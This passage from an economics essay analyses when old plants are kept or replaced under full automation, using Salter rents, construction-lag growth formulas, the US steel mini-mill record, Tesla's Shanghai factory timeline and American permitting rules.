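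Until the price falls that far, old plants can be very profitable because their operating costs are well below the full cost a newcomer would face. Salter analysed this advantage in industries where a newcomer must invest a large sum, and *Rents in the energy sector* (2021) suggests calling it "Salter rent".

### Why rising wages used to close old plants

Vintage capital models are economic models that keep track of when each plant was built. In *The Aggregation of Capital over Vintages*, Diewert (2008) traces them to a 1960 complaint by the economist Robert Solow. Solow thought that most innovations needed new equipment, but the standard growth model of the time treated technical progress as if it improved old and new machines equally.

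In a 1966 model by Solow, James Tobin and two colleagues, each machine needs a fixed number of workers for as long as it runs. Newer machines need fewer workers per unit of output, and wages rise as the economy becomes more productive. Eventually an old machine's output sells for less than the wages of the workers who run it, and the owner retires the machine although it still works. According to *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, by Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro, research on such models collapsed in the late 1960s, partly because they were so hard to solve, and revived in the 1990s.

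In Ab. Rashid's figures for Malaysia, wages slightly more than doubled between 1978 and 1987, while the prices of materials rose by about 30%. The average production methods of 1978 generally needed more labour than those of 1983, so rising wages would have raised their costs more. However, the comparison uses averages for whole industries and does not follow individual plants to closure.

Full automation might reduce this pressure to replace old plants. Suppose that an old plant costs $100 a year to run, including $30 in wages, and that a new plant without workers would cost $60. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for roughly 8% of the current wage. If robots could do the same jobs in the old plant, its operating cost would fall to about $72, and a new plant would save only $12 a year instead of $40. With a capital charge of 8%, the owner would replace the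 old plant only if a new one cost less than about $155, compared with $500 without the robots.

Workers could also keep old plants open by accepting less pay. Salter warned against setting wages by what each industry could afford, because low wages would preserve industries that ought to shrink. People competing with robots might accept low wages because they have few better offers, and this could keep an old factory open longer than its equipment would otherwise allow.

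### Cheap capital and high returns pull in opposite directions

The same two plants show how automation could either shorten or lengthen the life of old capital. Without the robots, the old plant costs $100 a year to run and the new one $60. If the new plant costs $500 to build, interest is 5% and depreciation is 3%, the annual capital charge is 8% of $500, or $40. The new plant's full cost is then $100 a year, the same as the old plant's running cost, so the owner has no reason to prefer either.

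If automation halves the price of a new plant to $250, the annual capital charge falls to $20 and the full annual cost to $80, so the owner scraps the old plant. But if investors in a fast-growing economy can earn 60% a year by building automated plants elsewhere, the capital charge rises to 63% of the new plant's price, or $157.50 a year. The new plant's full cost is then $217.50 a year, and the owner keeps the old one.

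| Required return | Full yearly cost if new plant costs $500 | Full yearly cost if new plant costs $250 | Full yearly cost if new plant costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $80 | $64 |
| 20% | $175 | $117.50 | $71.50 |
| 60% | $375 | $217.50 | $91.50 |

The old plant survives wherever the figure is above $100. Saving $40 a year justifies spending $500 (12.5 years of savings) when investors require a 5% return, but only about $63 (19 months of savings) when they require 60%.

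The example also shows why investors would expand capacity before replacing it. Suppose customers will pay $217.50 for one plant's yearly output. A new $250 plant that adds to the total supply earns $157.50 a year above its operating cost, a 60% return after depreciation. If it replaces an old plant, the gain is only the $40 a year saved on operating costs, a 13% return after depreciation, because the old plant would have produced the same goods anyway. An investor with $250 would therefore add a plant and leave the old one running, and the old plant's owner would collect a Salter rent of $117.50 a year.

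As the boom slowed, it would protect old plants less. Investors would accept lower returns, more of them would build, and the price of the product would fall. In this example, the old plant closes once the required return drops below 13%. Many old factories might therefore keep running through the years of fastest growth and shut soon afterwards. The timing would vary between industries, since a glut in one could lower its prices and close its old plants while the rest of the economy was still booming.

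If only one industry's plants became very cheap, owners would close its old ones even when returns were high, as the last column of the table suggests. If all capital became cheaper, returns would rise as well, because each dollar invested would produce more. In the single-industry economy used earlier to explain the maximum growth rate, $100 of yearly output requires $75 of capital, $50 of materials and energy, and $5 to replace what wears out. The return is 60%, and the capital charge is $50. If capital cost half as much, the return would be 127%, but the charge would still be $50. An old plant in that economy is therefore worth running until its operating cost reaches $100, the full price of its output, however cheap new plants become.

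Owners may also wait when prices are falling. Anyone who builds a plant this year, when the same plant will cost 20% less next year, loses that 20% on top of ordinary wear. With interest at 5%, this would raise the annual charge on the $250 plant from 8% to 28% and bring its full cost to $130 a year, so the owner would keep the old plant for now. Rapid improvement in construction robots could therefore delay some replacements even at today's interest rates.

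All these examples assume that the new plant saves a moderate amount. Even if a new plant could make the same goods for $10 a year instead of $60, its owner would save only $90 a year by closing the old one, less than the annual charge of $157.50 on a $250 plant at a required return of 60%. Owners would be more likely to replace an old plant that wasted something scarce. If it used so much electricity that a power shortage raised its operating cost from $100 to $300 a year, while a new plant's rose only to $80, replacement would save $220 a year, which is more than the charge.

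### Converting a building or clearing its site

Owners can retrofit an old plant instead of leaving it alone or replacing it. Suppose a $50 retrofit would cut the plant's annual operating cost from $100 to $80. At a capital charge of 8%, the retrofit costs $4 a year. The total annual cost is then $84, lower than that of either the unchanged plant or a new $500 plant. If investors require 60%, the retrofit costs $31.50 a year and isn't worth doing, but a $20 retrofit with the same effect would still be worthwhile.

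Retrofits in a booming economy would therefore have to pay for themselves within about a year and a half. Adding robots to run a night shift or installing better control software might do so, but moving every machine to create a more efficient layout might not. A building can also be worth converting because of its site, as when developers take over old factories for computing because they have power.

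If the owner wants the site for a new building, the choice also depends on what the old building earns and what it costs to remove. Let r be the required return and d the new building's depreciation rate. Redevelopment pays when

new income − (r + d) × construction cost − r × demolition cost > old income

Both incomes are yearly and exclude operating costs. The demolition cost carries no depreciation, because a cleared site does not wear out.

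For example, an old factory might earn $4 million a year. Its owner could demolish it for $10 million and spend $80 million on a new one that would earn $12 million a year. With r at 5% and d at 3%, the annual charges come to $6.9 million, which leaves $5.1 million from the new factory. That is $1.1 million more than the old one earns, so redevelopment pays. If r were 20%, the charges would come to $20.4 million and the owner would keep the old factory.

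Even when redevelopment pays, building on an empty site may pay better, because the owner can keep the income from the old factory. Using the old site effectively costs $4 million a year in lost income plus $500,000 a year for demolition, so an empty site is the better choice if it costs less than $4.5 million a year. Fifty acres of rural land at $10,000 an acre would cost only $25,000 a year at 5% interest. At $2 million an acre, on the edge of a rich city, the same area would cost $5 million a year, and knocking down the old factory would be slightly cheaper.

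In this example, most of the cost of reusing the site is the income the old factory still earns. If robots demolished buildings for free, the cost would fall from $4.5 million to $4 million, which would change few decisions. The rule suggests that owners would redevelop mostly in crowded places or where their buildings had stopped earning money.

Offices could fall into that last group. In Binder's analysis of an economy where machines do all the work, the largest saving of capital comes from no longer needing the offices and commercial buildings that now house white-collar and retail workers. Office towers would lose tenants to automation rather than to more efficient towers. Under Salter's rule, the owner of a half-empty tower would close it as soon as the remaining rent no longer covered heating, repairs and taxes.

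An owner can close a building without demolishing it. An empty tower costs little to leave standing, and its owner may wait years to see whether apartments, laboratories or something else would be the best use of the site. A city could therefore look much the same after many of its buildings had stopped contributing to production.

### Building for the short term

High required returns would also lead firms to build cheaper, less durable buildings. A solid factory might cost $100 per unit of capacity and depreciate by 3% a year, while a light shed with the same capacity might cost $60 and depreciate by 12%. At a required return of 5%, the yearly cost, including depreciation, is $8 for the factory and $10.20 for the shed. At 60%, it is $63 for the factory and $43.20 for the shed. The two cost the same at a required return of 10.5%, and the shed is cheaper at any higher return.

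This is why Binder expects a fast-growing economy to prefer disposable infrastructure. In the third part of his series, he estimates how much faster the economy could grow as a result. He assumes that designs needing less capital per unit of output wear out faster, and that this penalty starts small and increases as more capital is cut. To set the size of the penalty, he assumes that today's designs are the cheapest possible at today's real interest rate of about 5%. He then calculates which design would be cheapest at much higher returns.

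Binder limits how much lighter engineers could make each kind of capital, because without limits the calculation produces changes he considers very unrealistic. A foundation has to carry the weight of the building whether it stands for five years or fifty, power cables have to be thick enough for their current, and furnace linings have to withstand the heat. With these limits, short-lived capital raises the maximum growth rate from 68% to just under 85% a year, and the doubling time falls from about twelve months to ten. These figures come from a version of the model in which plants run day and night and builders work as fast as anyone has shown to be possible. About half the gain in growth comes from structures, and most of the rest from vehicles, machinery and other equipment.

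The ceilings are the weakest part of the estimate. They come from the AI model Claude, which listed the main components of each kind of capital and judged which had room for a cheaper design. Binder says that no measurements support them and that he isn't sure firms could achieve them. He has more confidence in the total than in the individual figures, since most kinds of capital contain parts that engineers can't shrink much. He also calculated the effect of a uniform 10% reduction, which he thinks is probably too cautious.

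His assumption about today's designs may also be wrong. Building codes and lenders influence how solid a factory is, so some owners may already have more durable buildings than they would choose. If the rules changed, owners could save more than his calculation implies.

Short-lived buildings would make the next change of technology easier. If the stock of structures grew by 60% a year, replacement would take up about 17% of investment at a depreciation rate of 12% a year, compared with 5% at a rate of 3%. Once growth stopped, half of the structures would be gone in about six years at the higher rate, compared with 23 years at the lower one. Factories built during the boom might then disappear before some of the sturdier old buildings around them.

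### How mini-mills grew beside integrated steelworks

The American steel industry is a good test of Salter's rule because a new kind of plant competed with an old one for more than forty years. Integrated mills make iron from ore in a blast furnace and turn it into steel with oxygen. Mini-mills melt scrap in an electric arc furnace. They are smaller and need less capital for the same sales. An integrated mill can't be converted into a mini-mill, so a steelmaker who wanted the new technology had to build a new plant.

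In *Reallocation and Technology* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2015), Collard-Wexler and De Loecker used confidential US census data to follow individual mills from 1963 to 2002. They sorted mills by their furnaces or, when the census had not asked about furnaces, by the materials they bought. They then estimated each mill's total factor productivity, counting labour, capital and materials as inputs. The estimates allow for differences in the prices that mills paid and received, and for the tendency of weak mills to close and drop out of the data.

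New mills arrived in large numbers well before the old ones had gone:

| Period | Mini-mills entering | Mini-mills leaving | Integrated mills entering | Integrated mills leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–72 | 17 | too few to disclose | 12 | too few to disclose |
| 1973–82 | 39 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1983–92 | 43 | 26 | 12 | 21 |
| 1993–2002 | too few to disclose | 17 | too few to disclose | 24 |

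Between 1973 and 1992, 82 mini-mills entered the steel industry while 41 integrated mills left it. About 9% of steel firms owned at least one mill of each kind, and these firms made 43% of the industry's output. Their managers knew how to build a mini-mill and still kept integrated mills open, which is what Salter's rule predicts if the old mills were covering their operating costs.

Whether an integrated mill closed depended largely on what it made. At first, mini-mills could make only lower-quality steel, such as bars for reinforcing concrete. Their share of hot-rolled bar rose from 24% in 1977 to 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002, but in 1997 they still made only about 15% of sheet steel, which goes into products such as cars. While mini-mills were gaining market share in the early 1980s, the prices of bar and semi-finished steel fell by about 10% more than the price of sheet. An integrated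 mill that made only sheet in 1963 was 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than one that made only bar. That estimate comes from just 78 mills, and it is smaller and less certain after adjusting for their size and productivity.

This fits Ab. Rashid's account of how prices close old plants. New mills that could make the same product pushed its price towards their own full cost, and old mills with higher operating costs shut. Old mills stayed open where new ones could not yet compete.

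Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that mini-mills were on average 7.5% more productive than integrated mills, although a simpler statistical method puts the advantage at only about 2%. Industry productivity rose by 22% between 1963 and 2002. In the abstract of the published article, they attribute a third of that growth to mini-mills displacing the older technology, but the detailed breakdown in the draft gives 23%. Another 30% of the growth came from less productive integrated mills closing or losing business to better ones. By 2002 the surviving integrated mills were about as productive as mini-mills.

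The old integrated mills closed only a little faster than the 3% a year used earlier as the retirement rate for old structures, even though they faced a better technology, foreign competition and a market that was no longer growing. About 23% of the mills operating in 1963 were still open 39 years later, which implies an average closure rate of 3.8% a year, at least when counted in mills rather than tonnes of capacity.

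Old plants could last longer or close sooner in an automated economy than they did in the steel industry. American steel production fell from 130 million tons in 1960 to 110 million in 2000, so new mills could grow only by taking customers from old ones. In a boom there would be customers for both old and new plants, and high returns elsewhere would discourage owners from replacing anything that still made money. But a fully automated plant might have a much larger advantage than 7.5%. The old steel mills also faced rising imports as well as competition from mini-mills, though the study estimates that foreign competition could explain at most a third of the industry's productivity growth.

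### Work that has to happen in existing buildings

Steel can be shipped a thousand miles, but some services have to be provided where people are. An elderly woman who needs help getting out of bed needs it in her bedroom. A new automated building on cheap land can replace her home only if she is willing to move there, so Salter's comparison between old and new plant hardly applies. The practical choice is between adapting her home and sending a machine that can work in it as it is.

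Rebuilding homes to suit simpler machines would rarely be worth the money. Suppose a general-purpose robot costs $30,000 and can climb stairs, open doors and step over a rug. In a house designed for machines, a $5,000 device on rails might do the same work. With interest at 5% and depreciation at 15%, the robot costs $6,000 a year and the device $1,000, so the special house saves $5,000 a year. If the house costs $400,000 to build and depreciates by 1% a year, interest and depreciation on it come to $24,000 a year. At today's interest rates, construction costs would have to fall by almost 80% before the saving on robots alone justified a new house.

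Smaller changes could make more sense. A ramp, a wider bathroom door or a rail above the bed might let a cheaper robot do the job, and builders can install these without making anyone move out. Families will also care about things that a capital charge leaves out, such as a garden or a longtime neighbour.

Hospitals can move only some of their work off site. A remote automated plant could wash sheets, sterilise instruments or analyse blood samples, as long as deliveries were quick enough. Staff or robots would still have to turn patients over, draw blood and clean rooms on the ward. A robot doing these jobs in an existing hospital must fit through the doors, share the lifts with trolleys and work safely around visitors.

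It is also hard to rebuild a hospital while using it. A factory owner can build up stock and close for six months, but patients keep arriving. Managers can renovate one ward at a time if they have spare beds, or build a new wing next door and move patients into it. Both take space that a crowded city hospital may not have. Until it finds that space, its robots will have to work in corridors and bathrooms designed for nurses.

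## How fast new factories and power plants can be built

A factory under construction uses up steel, machinery and labor but produces nothing until it opens. The construction lag is the time between when resources are committed to new capital and when it starts producing. A lag of a year or two hardly affects growth in an economy that grows by 3% a year, but a two-year lag would cut growth by more than half in an economy that could otherwise grow by 80% a year.

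### Why delay costs more when growth is fast

Suppose each dollar of working capital produces *a* dollars of new capital a year, and new capital starts work L years after the economy has spent resources on it. The capital that starts work today is then the product of a smaller economy, because L years ago the stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The growth rate g must therefore satisfy

g = a × exp(−gL)

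Because g is on both sides, this is easiest to solve by repeated guessing. If *a* is 0.8 and the lag is three months, a first guess of 0.8 for g on the right-hand side gives 0.65. Putting 0.65 back in gives 0.68, and further rounds barely change it.

| Construction lag | Growth if a = 3% | Growth if a = 20% | Growth if a = 80% | Growth if a = 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 20% | 80% | 200% |
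| 3 months | 3.0% | 19% | 68% | 141% |
| 6 months | 3.0% | 18% | 59% | 113% |
| 1 year | 2.9% | 17% | 49% | 85% |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 15% | 38% | 60% |

Long lags also reduce the benefit of more productive capital. Raising *a* from 80% to 200% multiplies growth by 2.5 if new plants open immediately, but only by 1.6 if they take two years to open. A very productive economy would gain more from building faster than from making its factories even more productive.

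### What lags do to Binder's estimates

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives structures and equipment separate lags. Today's capital costs already include some interest for the time that money is tied up during construction, so he adds only the extra cost of waiting in a fast-growing economy. With plants running day and night and robots at their expected cost, he gets these growth rates:

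| Structure lag | No equipment lag | Equipment lag of 3 months | Equipment lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 70% | 64% |
| 3 months | 73% | 66% | 61% |
| 6 months | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 1 year | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| 2 years | 49% | 47% | 46% |

Each lag is about half the construction time it represents, because builders use materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations sit unused for six months and the last fittings for almost no time, so the average lag is about three months. The bottom row therefore describes buildings that take roughly four years to build. Even then, a mature automated economy would double in about a year and a half, so slow construction alone could not bring its growth down to ordinary rates.

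Binder's main estimates assume a lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. They are 59% a year with plants running day and night and 95% with no stoppages. Without the lags, they would be 70% and 120%.

Construction time matters more at the beginning of the transition from today's economy. In Binder's model of that transition, every kind of new capital has the same construction lag. The table shows how many years utilities take to double their output with plants running day and night.

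| Limit on saving | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A half-year lag adds 1.5 to 1.7 years, about three times its own length, because each round of building, starting with the machine makers' own plant, has to wait for the one before. Binder thinks the first doubling most plausibly takes four to five years. With a half-year lag and saving limited to half of output, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

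Binder later gave each industry its own lag, based on how long things take to make rather than how long customers wait. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years for a factory to start on it. A ship's hull takes about a year, after a similar wait. He used these lags, cut to the fastest times anyone has achieved, to calculate the 68% growth rate that is his baseline for short-lived buildings. The lags leave out all the time developers now spend on approvals.

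Ignoring queues makes sense for a mature automated economy, because long queues mean there are too few transformer factories, and an economy already growing at its maximum rate would have enough. In the first few years, though, developers would still have to wait for transformers. The transition model captures only some of this delay, because its industry categories are too broad to show a shortage of a particular product, such as transformers or robot gears.

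### What took 168 days in Shanghai

Binder cites Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which he says was "built in 168 days", to show that large factories can go up in about six months. But the 168 days are working days and refer to the plant's power supply.

Tesla's Shanghai factory received electricity on 17 October 2019, 168 working days after Tesla applied for a power supply, according to a figure from China's Xinhua news agency cited in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (Monika, 2019). At five days a week, that is nearly eight months. The electricity company, State Grid, said the connection project itself took six months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Shanghai Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply*.

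Journalists soon applied the 168-day figure to the whole factory. The text of Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) correctly describes the 168 days as the time from permits to connecting the electricity, but its subheading says Tesla went from permits to "a finished plant" in that time. A photo caption in Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai's Gigafactory* (2021) gives 168 working days as the time needed to finish building the factory.

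Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the Shanghai Gigafactory took ten months to go from ground-breaking in January to readiness for production in October. Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019) gives dates for the earlier agreement and the land, and Liao's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish* (2019) covers the building inspection. Tesla (2020) reported on production at the end of the year.

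| Date | Stage | Months from ground-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla signs an agreement with the city | 6 before |
| October 2018 | Tesla gets approval to use the land | 3 before |
| January 2019 | Ground-breaking | 0 |
| August 2019 | First phase of construction passes inspection | 7 |
| October 2019 | Power arrives and trial production begins | 9 to 10 |
| Early January 2020 | Nearly 1,000 saleable cars made | 12 |

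By January 2020 Tesla had also shown that the plant could build more than 3,000 cars a week, roughly the 150,000 a year it was equipped to make. That rate did not include battery packs, which the plant had only just started to produce. The power supply was also incomplete, since State Grid planned to increase it eightfold.

The correction hardly affects Binder's growth estimates, because his six-month lag for structures corresponds to a building time of about a year, which is longer than Tesla's Shanghai factory took. But the correction weakens his suggestion that robot crews could put up industrial structures in three to six months, since Tesla's builders needed seven months for the first phase of construction alone.

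### Typical and record times

Tesla later built a battery factory in the same part of Shanghai. The factory made its first product nine months after Tesla acquired the land, compared with 12 months for the car plant, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation*. Most factories take one to two years to build.

| Project | Slower or typical case | Fast case |
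|---|---|---|
| Factory | 1 to 2 years | 9 months to the first product (Tesla batteries, Shanghai) |
| Advanced chip plant | About 3.5 years to volume production (TSMC, Arizona) | About 2.7 years (TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan) |
| Nuclear reactor | About 10 years (Vogtle 3, Georgia) | About 4 years (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan) |
| City power connection at 220 kilovolts | About a year | Under 6 months (Tesla's car plant, Shanghai) |

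Much work can remain after a chip plant's building is finished. TSMC's Kumamoto plant officially opened in February 2024, less than two years after construction began, but did not reach volume production until that December.

The power connection needed 55 kilometres of cable and about 17 kilometres of ducts. Lin (2019), in *Lingang New Area aims to be world-class trade zone*, reported that it took almost half the usual time for a project of that size. A manager at the local development company credited the company's early involvement. This kind of help is hard to extend to every project at once, because an electricity company that gives one factory priority makes others wait. An automated economy would have to match these records routinely, on thousands of sites competing for the same transformers and cranes.

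Retrofits can be faster still. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the builders of the Colossus data centre started with an existing factory building and took 122 days.

Solar farms are easier to build quickly than most power stations. Crews repeat the same small job thousands of times, and the owner can switch on each block of panels once it has a grid connection. If an 18-month project opened one block a month, most panels would start generating within weeks of being installed, whereas a nuclear reactor generates nothing until almost all of it is finished.

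### Which steps could go faster

Some parts of a project take a long time because they require a lot of work, and others because something has to harden, dry, arrive or pass a test.

| Step | What AI and more labour could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing plans, checking them and adapting old ones | Testing the ground or a new process |
| Site work | Digging, levelling and laying pipes at night | Soft ground settling under a load |
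| Structure | Assembly by many crews at once | Concrete hardening |
| Equipment | Installation, and manufacture if there are enough machine makers | Making each machine, such as three months for a transformer |
| Commissioning | Finding and fixing faults | Drying furnace linings and conditioning catalysts |
| Learning to run at full output | Copying solutions from other plants | Waiting for each trial batch to finish |

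Concrete curing is the best-known physical limit on construction speed, but it rarely determines how long a project takes. Engineers usually specify the strength that concrete must reach after 28 days, and crews can often build on it well before then. They can also use concrete parts that cure in a factory while other crews prepare the site. The curing time allowed for these parts in Binder's data is two weeks.

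Suppose a 12-month project consists of eight months of work and four months of unavoidable waiting. Robots working around the clock, instead of builders' usual 40 hours a week, could do the work in about two months. The project would then take about six months, so working roughly four times as many hours a week would only halve the total time. Even with infinitely fast robots, the project would take four months.

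Learning to run a new factory can take as long as building it. Tesla's Shanghai battery factory was designed to make 10,000 Megapacks, which are large batteries for the power grid, a year. It produced its 1,000th on 29 July 2025, less than six months after production began, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory ships 1,000th Megapack to Europe* (2025). That is about a fifth of the planned rate, although a shortage of orders or parts may have limited output as well as inexperience.

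A slow start has a similar effect to a longer construction lag. If builders spend resources evenly over ten months, the average lag is five months. If output then rises steadily from zero to full over the next six months, the effective lag rises by three months to eight. With *a* at 80%, an eight-month lag allows growth of 55% a year, compared with 62% for a five-month lag.

AI could shorten this learning period, as long as new plants were similar enough to share solutions. Chips would be among the hardest cases, because engineers who change an early step in making an advanced chip may wait three months to see the result. They can test many changes at once, but they can complete only about four rounds a year if each round builds on the last. Binder assumes that AI would cut both production cycles and the start-up time of new plants to about a third.

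### How much faster building is worth

In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue that building much faster than usual costs much more. They say the number of robots could double in five months only if new factories took weeks to build instead of one to two years. They expect this speedup, which they put at 50-fold, to add very large costs and probably to require new technology. They think the extra cost would be small if the number of robots doubled every two years.

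A fifty-fold speedup, which would mean finishing a factory in one or two weeks, is probably more than is needed. If construction could take up half of a five-month doubling time, or about eleven weeks, a speedup of five to ten times would be enough. Eleven weeks is still much less time than Tesla took in Shanghai. The note gives no data on how costs rise with construction speed, so it does not show at what speed the extra cost would become prohibitive.

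The lag formula gives the most that an economy should be willing to pay for speed. If buildings and machines cost more, each dollar of output buys less capital, so *a* falls. Bringing the opening forward by a time t leaves growth unchanged if the cost rises by a factor of

exp(g × t)

With a one-year lag and *a* at 80%, the economy grows by 49% a year. It would then be worth paying up to 28% more for construction to open plants six months earlier. For a firm with a required return of 5%, it would be worth paying only about 2.5% more.

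Today's building times are not necessarily a limit. Most owners gain little by opening a few months early, so they have little reason to pay for night shifts or duplicate equipment. Tesla had an unusually strong reason to hurry in Shanghai, because cars made there would escape China's 25% import duty, as Bloomberg Businessweek noted. In a booming economy, almost every owner would have a strong reason to hurry.

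The value of building faster is still limited. Doubling a plant's cost to finish it six months early would be worthwhile only in an economy growing by more than 139% a year.

Fast construction is not always expensive. Tesla reported that its Shanghai plant cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its American production system for the same car. This shows that a good design and experience can outweigh the cost of working quickly, but not that hurrying saved money, since building costs are lower in China and Tesla had learned from its earlier plant.

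### Construction productivity and robots

Construction has a poor record of improving its methods. By official measures, the average American construction worker adds less value, adjusted for inflation, than in 1970, while output per hour across American business has more than doubled.

Part of the decline in construction productivity may be a measurement error. If statisticians underestimate how much buildings have improved, they count some of the improvement as inflation instead of output. Builders have also moved some of the easiest work to factories that make windows, roof trusses and other parts, and the resulting gains count as manufacturing productivity.

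Other explanations concern how the industry works. Each building usually differs from the last, so crews cannot perfect a single design as a car factory can. Firms are often small, and separate contractors for steel, pipes and wiring have to wait for one another. Stricter building rules have also added work, some of which makes buildings safer without adding to measured output.

Low productivity would matter less if robot labour were cheap, because a builder could use more of it. But some of the low productivity comes from poor coordination, which could still cause delays that extra robots would not prevent, such as when pipes can't be installed because the walls are in the wrong place.

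Construction robots had changed little of this by 2026, although some did particular jobs well. A robot from the company Dusty, for example, marks the positions of walls and fittings on the floor so that workers do not have to measure them by hand. Korn Ferry, a consultancy, reports that the robot does in a couple of days what can take skilled workers weeks. If a year-long project needed three weeks of marking out and a robot did it in two days, the project would finish about 5% sooner. The saving would be smaller if other crews could have worked during those three weeks.

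There is even less evidence on AI planning. ENR's *AI in Construction*, a trade-press article, describes models that can revise an image of a design within minutes, but reports that the effect on the construction workforce has been hard to measure. Faster drawings shorten a project only if crews would otherwise have to wait for them.

Existing automation suits prefabrication better than on-site construction, because prefabrication moves work into a factory. Tesla, for example, assembles each Megapack battery in a factory and delivers it as a single unit. In its 2019 update, Tesla said this made installation faster and cheaper, but it did not give installation times. A power project made up of identical batteries or solar panels could do most of its work in factories, but a steelworks would still need large foundations and furnaces built on site.

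Repeating a design could help with larger plants too. After finishing the Shanghai factory, Tesla applied what it had learned there when it installed equipment for a new car model at its plant in Fremont, California. The work went faster than planned, and Tesla expected the new production lines to cost about half as much per unit of capacity as its existing American ones. An automated economy that built the same factory hundreds of times would have far more chances to improve in this way, as long as the design did not change each time.

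## Permits and local consent

The fastest construction times in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* exclude the time needed for approvals. Today a developer can spend longer getting permission for a plant than building it, and neighbours, councils and competing firms may try to stop it. If they could still block projects, permission could limit growth even when labour and machines no longer did. Binder argues that builders would go wherever they were allowed to build.

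### What a large plant needs

An American factory needs several approvals from different authorities. The table shows the usual order, though it varies between states.

| Approval | Who decides | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, which sets what each piece of land may be used for | City or county | Usually first |
| Environmental review | Federal or state agency | Alongside zoning, but before that agency issues its own permit |
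| Air permit | Usually a state agency | Alongside the others, but before construction |
| Water and wetland permits | State agencies and the Army Corps of Engineers | Often after the environmental review |
| Grid connection | Electricity company or grid operator | Alongside the others, though new power lines need permits too |
| Lawsuits | Courts | After an agency or council decides |

Suppose zoning takes six months, an environmental review two years, an air permit one year and a grid connection three years. They would take six and a half years one after another, or three years if they all ran at once. Halving the environmental review would save a year if the steps ran in sequence, but nothing if they ran at once, because the developer would still be waiting for the grid connection.

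Developers often take these steps one at a time because each costs money. Few would pay engineers to design a plant in enough detail for an air permit before knowing whether the council will let them build. In a booming economy, the time saved by overlapping the steps would often be worth the risk of wasting that money.

Many factories on private land need no federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires one only when a federal agency is involved, for example by funding a project or permitting it to fill in a wetland. Accepting federal subsidies could therefore bring chip plants under the act, so in October 2024 Congress exempted many of the subsidised plants.

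### How long approvals take

Official figures measure different things, so they give only a rough comparison between countries.

| Place | Process | Time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Full federal environmental reviews finished in 2010–18 | 4.5 years on average; median 3.5 |
| United States | Power plants completed in 2023, from connection request to operation | Nearly 5 years, typically |
| European Union | Approval of wind farms, before recent reforms | Up to 9 years |
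| China | Approval of construction projects, before and after a reform begun in 2018 | Over 200 working days, with a target of 120 |

The figures for federal reviews come from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, and those for power plants from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The power plant figure includes construction. The European Commission's nine years is an extreme, not an average. China's 120 working days, about five and a half months, was a government target, but Tesla took about as long in Shanghai, breaking ground six months after signing its agreement with the city.

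Approval time is hard to separate from building time, as chip plants show. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that new American chip plants took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s. He argues for faster permitting, but his figures leave out much of the approval process because they start when construction begins, and by then a builder normally has its main air permit. Chip plants also became larger and more complicated over those decades, which could explain part of the increase.

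### Why waiting for permission costs less than slow building

A developer waiting for permission has usually spent little of the plant's total cost. Suppose the developer spends 5% of that cost on land, design and applications, waits two years for approval and then builds. If the economy grows at a continuously compounded 60% a year, money invested elsewhere would have grown 3.3-fold in those two years. Because only the first 5% is tied up during the wait, the plant's effective cost rises by about 12%. If the finished plant instead stood idle for two years without a grid connection, its effective cost would rise 3.3-fold.

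Firms could also apply before they were ready to build. If the economy doubled every year and approval took two years, firms would need to apply for four times as many plants as they were starting to build. The first plants of the boom would still be delayed, unless developers had collected permits in advance. After that, growth could continue at its full rate as long as officials could handle twice as many applications each year as the year before.

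The number of approvals per year could therefore limit growth more than the time each one takes. If a country with 1,000 plants approved 100 new ones a year, it would need ten years to double its total and twenty to triple it, however cheap robots were. Firms would respond by building larger plants, but these would probably meet more opposition.

Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder describes his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, but his published model contains no regulation. The closest test uses his longest construction lag, and growth is still 49% a year, or a doubling about every 17 months. A long lag can reasonably represent slow approvals, but not a limit on how many plants officials approve, or a ban.

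### What had changed by December 2026

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects. *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill 249 to 176 despite opposition from Democratic leaders, civil rights organisations and environmental groups.

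The most detailed account of its contents is More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a guide by a group that campaigned against it. Federal agencies must finish a full environmental review within two years and a shorter one within one. Congress had already set those limits in 2023, so the larger changes are elsewhere:

- **Lawsuits.** Opponents have 150 days to sue. Judges who decide that an agency approved a project unlawfully under the environmental review rules can only tell it to correct the mistake, and the developer keeps its approval in the meantime.
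- **Permanence.** Once a private project has all its federal permits, an agency can revoke or reopen them only in six situations, such as fraud.
- **Compensation.** Developers of 46 types of energy project can sue if officials deliberately obstruct their type of project. A developer that wins receives 50 to 100% of what the project was expected to cost.

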